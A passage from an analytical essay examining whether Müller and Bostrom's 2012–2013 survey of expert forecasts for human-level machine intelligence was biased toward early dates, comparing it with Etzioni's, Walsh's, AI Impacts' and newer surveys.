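The table shows where the pooled medians fall among the numerical answers, ordered from earliest to latest, assuming all 170 respondents answered each part of the question.

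| Date | "Never" answers | Numerical answers | Median without "never" | Median with "never" last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 168 | Between 84th and 85th | Between 85th and 86th |
| 50% | 7 | 163 | 82nd | Between 85th and 86th |
| 90% | 28 | 142 | Between 71st and 72nd | Between 85th and 86th |

The 10% date moves by one place and would hardly change. The 50% date moves by three and a half places, to the year by which about 52% of the numerical answers fall. It could remain at 2040 if several people chose that year. The 90% date moves by 14 places, to the year by which about 60% of the numerical answers fall, so the published date of 2075 is probably too early as a summary of all the respondents' views. Calculating how many years too early would require the individual answers.

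Ranking the "never" answers last, after all the dates, could change a single group's median more than the overall median. The authors do not say which groups these answers came from. If all seven "never" answers for the 50% date came from the TOP100 group, its median would move from between the 11th and 12th of its 22 numerical answers to the 15th. The group medians, which also leave out "never", limit any reweighted 50% date to between 2040 and 2050. If they included those answers, the upper limit could be later than 2050.

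## What surveys of other samples show about the bias

After 2013, several researchers put similar questions to other groups of AI experts. Most of those groups gave later dates than Müller and Bostrom's respondents, as one would expect if the 2012–2013 sample was biased toward early dates. But the later surveys also differed in milestone, wording and year, and such differences can shift the median date by more than a decade.

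### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He complained that Bostrom's "main source of data on the advent of human-level intelligence" consisted of surveys of AI researchers' opinions, and presented his own survey.

According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous one-question survey to 193 of its Fellows, researchers with a long record of significant work in AI. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty Fellows answered, a response rate of 41%. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25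 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". The respondents included Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig.

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which covers 92.5% of the answers to his poll if "never" is included. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that his results were "entirely consistent" with those that Bostrom cites. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had also given dates over 25 years away, and for a lesser milestone. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. Dafoe and Russell also quote Bostrom, who did not expect an early arrival either, as saying that the survey's medians "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates".

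Dafoe and Russell were right on this point. Twenty-five years from 2016 is 2041, so a Fellow who expected HLMI in 2040 and superintelligence two years later would have ticked "more than 25 years", as would one who expected HLMI in 2090. The answers are therefore almost no help in judging whether 2040 was too early as a summary of expert opinion.

The "never" answers are a little more informative. A quarter of the Fellows chose "never", compared with 16% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents for the 90% date and 4% for the 50% date. Walsh thought the two surveys looked similar if Etzioni's question was treated as equivalent to the one about the 90% date, but warned against drawing many conclusions from such an ambiguous question. Superintelligence is also harder to achieve than HLMI, so the same people might well answer "never" more often when asked about it.

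Dafoe and Russell overstated their case when they wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers and didn't mention that this group supplied only 29 of the 170 responses. Their argument still holds, because the TOP100 group's median 50% date was 2050.

Etzioni responded in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he welcomed their agreement that claims about AI risk should rest on data. He did not address the argument that the two sets of results were compatible, and wrote only that they differed on many details and that "time will tell".

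### Walsh's repeat of the question

Toby Walsh's early 2017 survey is a much better test. He used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI and asked for the same three dates, but he recruited researchers from mainstream AI and robotics, whom he expected to be more cautious than AGI researchers. His 200 AI experts had published at AAAI in 2015 or IJCAI in 2011, both leading conferences. His 101 robotics experts were authors at a leading robotics conference or Fellows of a professional society. For comparison, he also surveyed 548 readers of the news website The Conversation.

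| Group | Responses | Median 10% date | Median 50% date | Median 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh, AI experts | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh, robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Walsh, non-experts | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| Müller and Bostrom, TOP100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom, all four groups | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The AI experts' 50% date is 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's pooled date and 11 years later than the TOP100 group's, so using the TOP100 group alone would close about half of the gap. Pooling the groups cannot explain the other 11 years, though chance might explain some of them, because the TOP100 median is based on only 29 answers.

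Walsh pointed out that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave forecasts closest to those of his non-experts. The two groups' median 50% dates are only a year apart, but this is weak evidence that the earlier sample lacked expertise. The non-experts were volunteers who had just read an article about an AI program beating top poker players, so they may have been more optimistic than the general public.

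Walsh's respondents chose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and Walsh estimated each median by interpolating between the two nearest dates. A median of 2061 means that fewer than half of the AI experts chose 2050 or earlier and more than half chose 2075 or earlier, so the middle respondent chose 2075. If people chose the option nearest to the year they had in mind, that respondent was thinking of a year between about 2063 and 2087. If they chose the first option that was late enough, the year was between 2051 and 2075. The figure of 2061 is imprecise, but the median is later than 2050 on either reading.

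The 90% dates are less reliable. "After 2100" has no upper limit, so the medians of 2109 and 2118 depend on an end date that Walsh does not state. He also does not say how he treated answers of "never", which Müller and Bostrom left out. Including those answers would make his dates later than theirs even if the two samples had identical views.

The order of the questions may have mattered too. Walsh asked about HLMI last, after respondents had judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation. Considering surgeons, teachers and electricians one at a time could remind people of obstacles they would overlook in a question about "most human professions".

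Walsh's survey also has no response rate for either group of experts. He kept sending questionnaires to the roboticists until at least 100 had replied, but did not report how many he sent. Sceptics may have been more willing to answer a survey about jobs than one connected with a book called *Superintelligence*, but there is no way to check this from the published results.

The four years between the surveys also complicate the comparison. Measured from the time of each survey, Müller and Bostrom's pooled date was 27 years away and the AI experts' date was 44 years away, a difference of 17 years instead of 21. The gap with the TOP100 group falls from 11 years to 7. But Walsh thought that recent advances in deep learning might have led people to give earlier dates. If so, his sample would have given even later dates in 2013, and the true difference between the samples would be larger than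 in the table.

### The surveys of conference authors

AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys on the subject. Its researchers write to everyone who published at major AI conferences in a given year, or to a random half of them. This sampling frame has a clear rule for membership and no special connection to AGI.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, for their original survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2022 survey drew on the same two conferences, and the 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues published the 2022 and 2023 results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

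| Survey year | Responses | Response rate | 10% date | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 |

Only some of the respondents received the HLMI question, and the 2047 date is based on 1,714 usable answers. A separate 2019 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI gives similar results. AI Impacts lists that survey's 50% date as 2059 and its response rate as 20% among authors from the same two conferences. It also lists a 2018 survey by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues with a 50% date of 2074. Some of the respondents to the 2018 survey came from a conference on human-level AI, so including people with that interest does not always make the median date earlier.

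All of these response rates are lower than Müller and Bostrom's 31%, so non-response bias could be larger. If non-respondents' dates were on average ten years later than respondents' dates, the survey's mean date would be 6.9 years too early at a response rate of 31% and 8.5 years too early at 15%. However, the AI Impacts researchers did much more than Müller and Bostrom to prevent such a difference and to look for one.

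The organisers' invitations disclosed little about the subject, which in 2023 they described as "the future of AI progress", but recipients could still recognise the organisers or follow links to earlier surveys. In 2023 they also offered each participant $50, after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate. Only 7.6% of the respondents had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive, so people with a special interest in the question did not dominate the sample. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the figure is that high.

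The researchers also used websites and other public records to compare people who answered with people who did not. This method needs no cooperation from non-respondents, unlike Müller and Bostrom's follow-up, which produced three answers. In 2016 the respondents had fewer citations than the non-respondents (2,741 on average against 4,528) and had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). Neither characteristic predicted when a person expected HLMI, so these differences probably had little effect on the result. In 2023 authors with at least 1,000 citations were again less likely to answer, and citation counts again had no significant effect on the dates.

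If highly cited researchers hold much the same views on timing as their colleagues, choosing the TOP100 group by citations should not have made its median unusually early or late. This inference is tentative, though, because the later samples contain few people as prominent as the hundred most-cited authors in the field.

Region made a bigger difference. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. In 2023, people educated in Asia gave dates 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they were 84% as likely to answer as the average author. They made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and whose region is known. Restoring them to their proper share, about 46%, would make the overall date roughly one year earlier. This non-response bias is small, and it makes the date later, not earlier as critics suspect.

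None of these checks measures what the non-respondents thought about HLMI. Researchers of the same age, region and citation count can disagree completely about it, and those who find the question silly may be less likely to respond.

The AI Impacts survey added new venues in 2023. Authors recruited only through these venues and authors from the original two conferences differed by about three months in their 50% dates for HLMI, so the choice of mainstream venue made little difference. The ten-year gap in Müller and Bostrom's survey was between mainstream researchers and AGI specialists, and the AI Impacts surveys do not compare those groups.

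### How much of the gap comes from the questions

The 2016 date is 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's pooled date, the same gap as for Walsh's AI experts. Not all of this gap should be attributed to sampling bias, because Grace, Salvatier and colleagues used a stricter definition of HLMI, under which machines must outdo people at every task. They noted that surveys with easier definitions should give earlier dates, other things being equal.

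The effect of the definition is unclear. Walsh's AI experts gave the same year, 2061, for the easier milestone. Respondents may react to the general idea of human-level AI and pay little attention to the exact threshold, or other differences between the two surveys may have cancelled out.

The AI Impacts surveys provide direct evidence on the effect of wording, because the researchers randomly assigned respondents different versions of a question. Half gave the year by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The other half gave the probability that it would exist after a fixed number of years. The two versions are logically equivalent, but in 2023 the 50% date was 17 years away with the first and 34 years away with the second. The first version's date, 2040, was the same as the pooled date in Müller and Bostrom's survey a decade earlier,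 although the 2023 milestone was harder.

A similar effect appeared in 2016, when people who named years gave estimates about 29% closer to the present. The 2016 date would be roughly 2053 or 2054 with Müller and Bostrom's style of question. Most of the gap with the TOP100 group would then disappear, so the harder definition would explain little of it. The gap with the pooled date would shrink to 13 or 14 years.

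Asking about occupations instead of tasks had an even larger effect. Some respondents estimated the date of "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date in 2023 was 2116, almost 70 years later than the date for HLMI, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The researchers are unsure why. These respondents had first considered several specific occupations, as Walsh's respondents had. Müller and Bostrom's definition also refers to professions, so it is unclear which of the two later questions matches it better.

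The surveys also combined answers differently. Müller and Bostrom used the median of respondents' 50% dates. AI Impacts fits a probability curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. This gives confident sceptics more influence than they have on a median. Suppose three people give HLMI a 60%, 50% and 0% chance of existing by 2040. The median of their 50% dates is 2040, but their average probability for that year is only 37%, so the averaged forecast reaches 50% later.

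The change in definition does not affect Walsh's result, and the AI Impacts results include response rates and checks on who answered. Both suggest that the pooled date is biased early. The evidence of bias in the TOP100 group's own date is much weaker, because it depends mainly on Walsh's coarse list of years.

### Newer surveys

The newest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports answers collected in April and May 2026 from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting world events.

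These dates leave out the 20% chance that agreement does not come this century. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional probability of 62.5%, which falls between the panel's 50% date of 2050 and its 75% date of 2065. The date comparable to Müller and Bostrom's is therefore in the late 2050s. The milestone again differs from theirs, as a system must outperform 90% of professionals on most tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute gives no response rate with these results, and people who agree to answer questions every month are a self-selected group.

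Grace notes that a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had 53% more respondents than the 2023 AI Impacts survey but a response rate of only 4%. Grace ran another AI Impacts survey in 2024, and in October 2025 she said its results were coming soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still uses the 2023 survey for its main HLMI date and repeats the warning that expert samples may contain too many optimists.

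### Representativeness and accuracy

The AI Impacts date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was released. The second shift is larger than the gap between the AGI and TOP100 groups. Even a perfectly representative survey in 2013 would have measured only the opinion of the time, which might have been far too cautious.

Recent progress suggests that it was. In 2023 the conference authors gave AI less than an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within ten years. By late 2026 AI had helped to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, and leading models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Neither achievement amounts to HLMI, which also covers professions that depend on physical work.

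Forecasters made the same kind of error over shorter periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and that superforecasters had expected even less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group in which half expected HLMI by 2030, and whose median forecasts for tests of AI research skills in 2025 were mostly accurate. This is a reason not to dismiss a group because its dates are early, although predicting test scores a year ahead does not establish that someone is right about when machines will match humans in most professions.

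News coverage is also a poor guide to the typical researcher, because journalists look for people who have changed their minds dramatically. For example, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November on experts who think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

The pooled date of 2040 will prove closer than the TOP100 group's 2050 if HLMI arrives before 2045, and closer than the 2061 forecast by Walsh's AI experts if it arrives before about 2050. An early arrival would not prove the later forecasts unreasonable. The median AI expert in Walsh's survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035.
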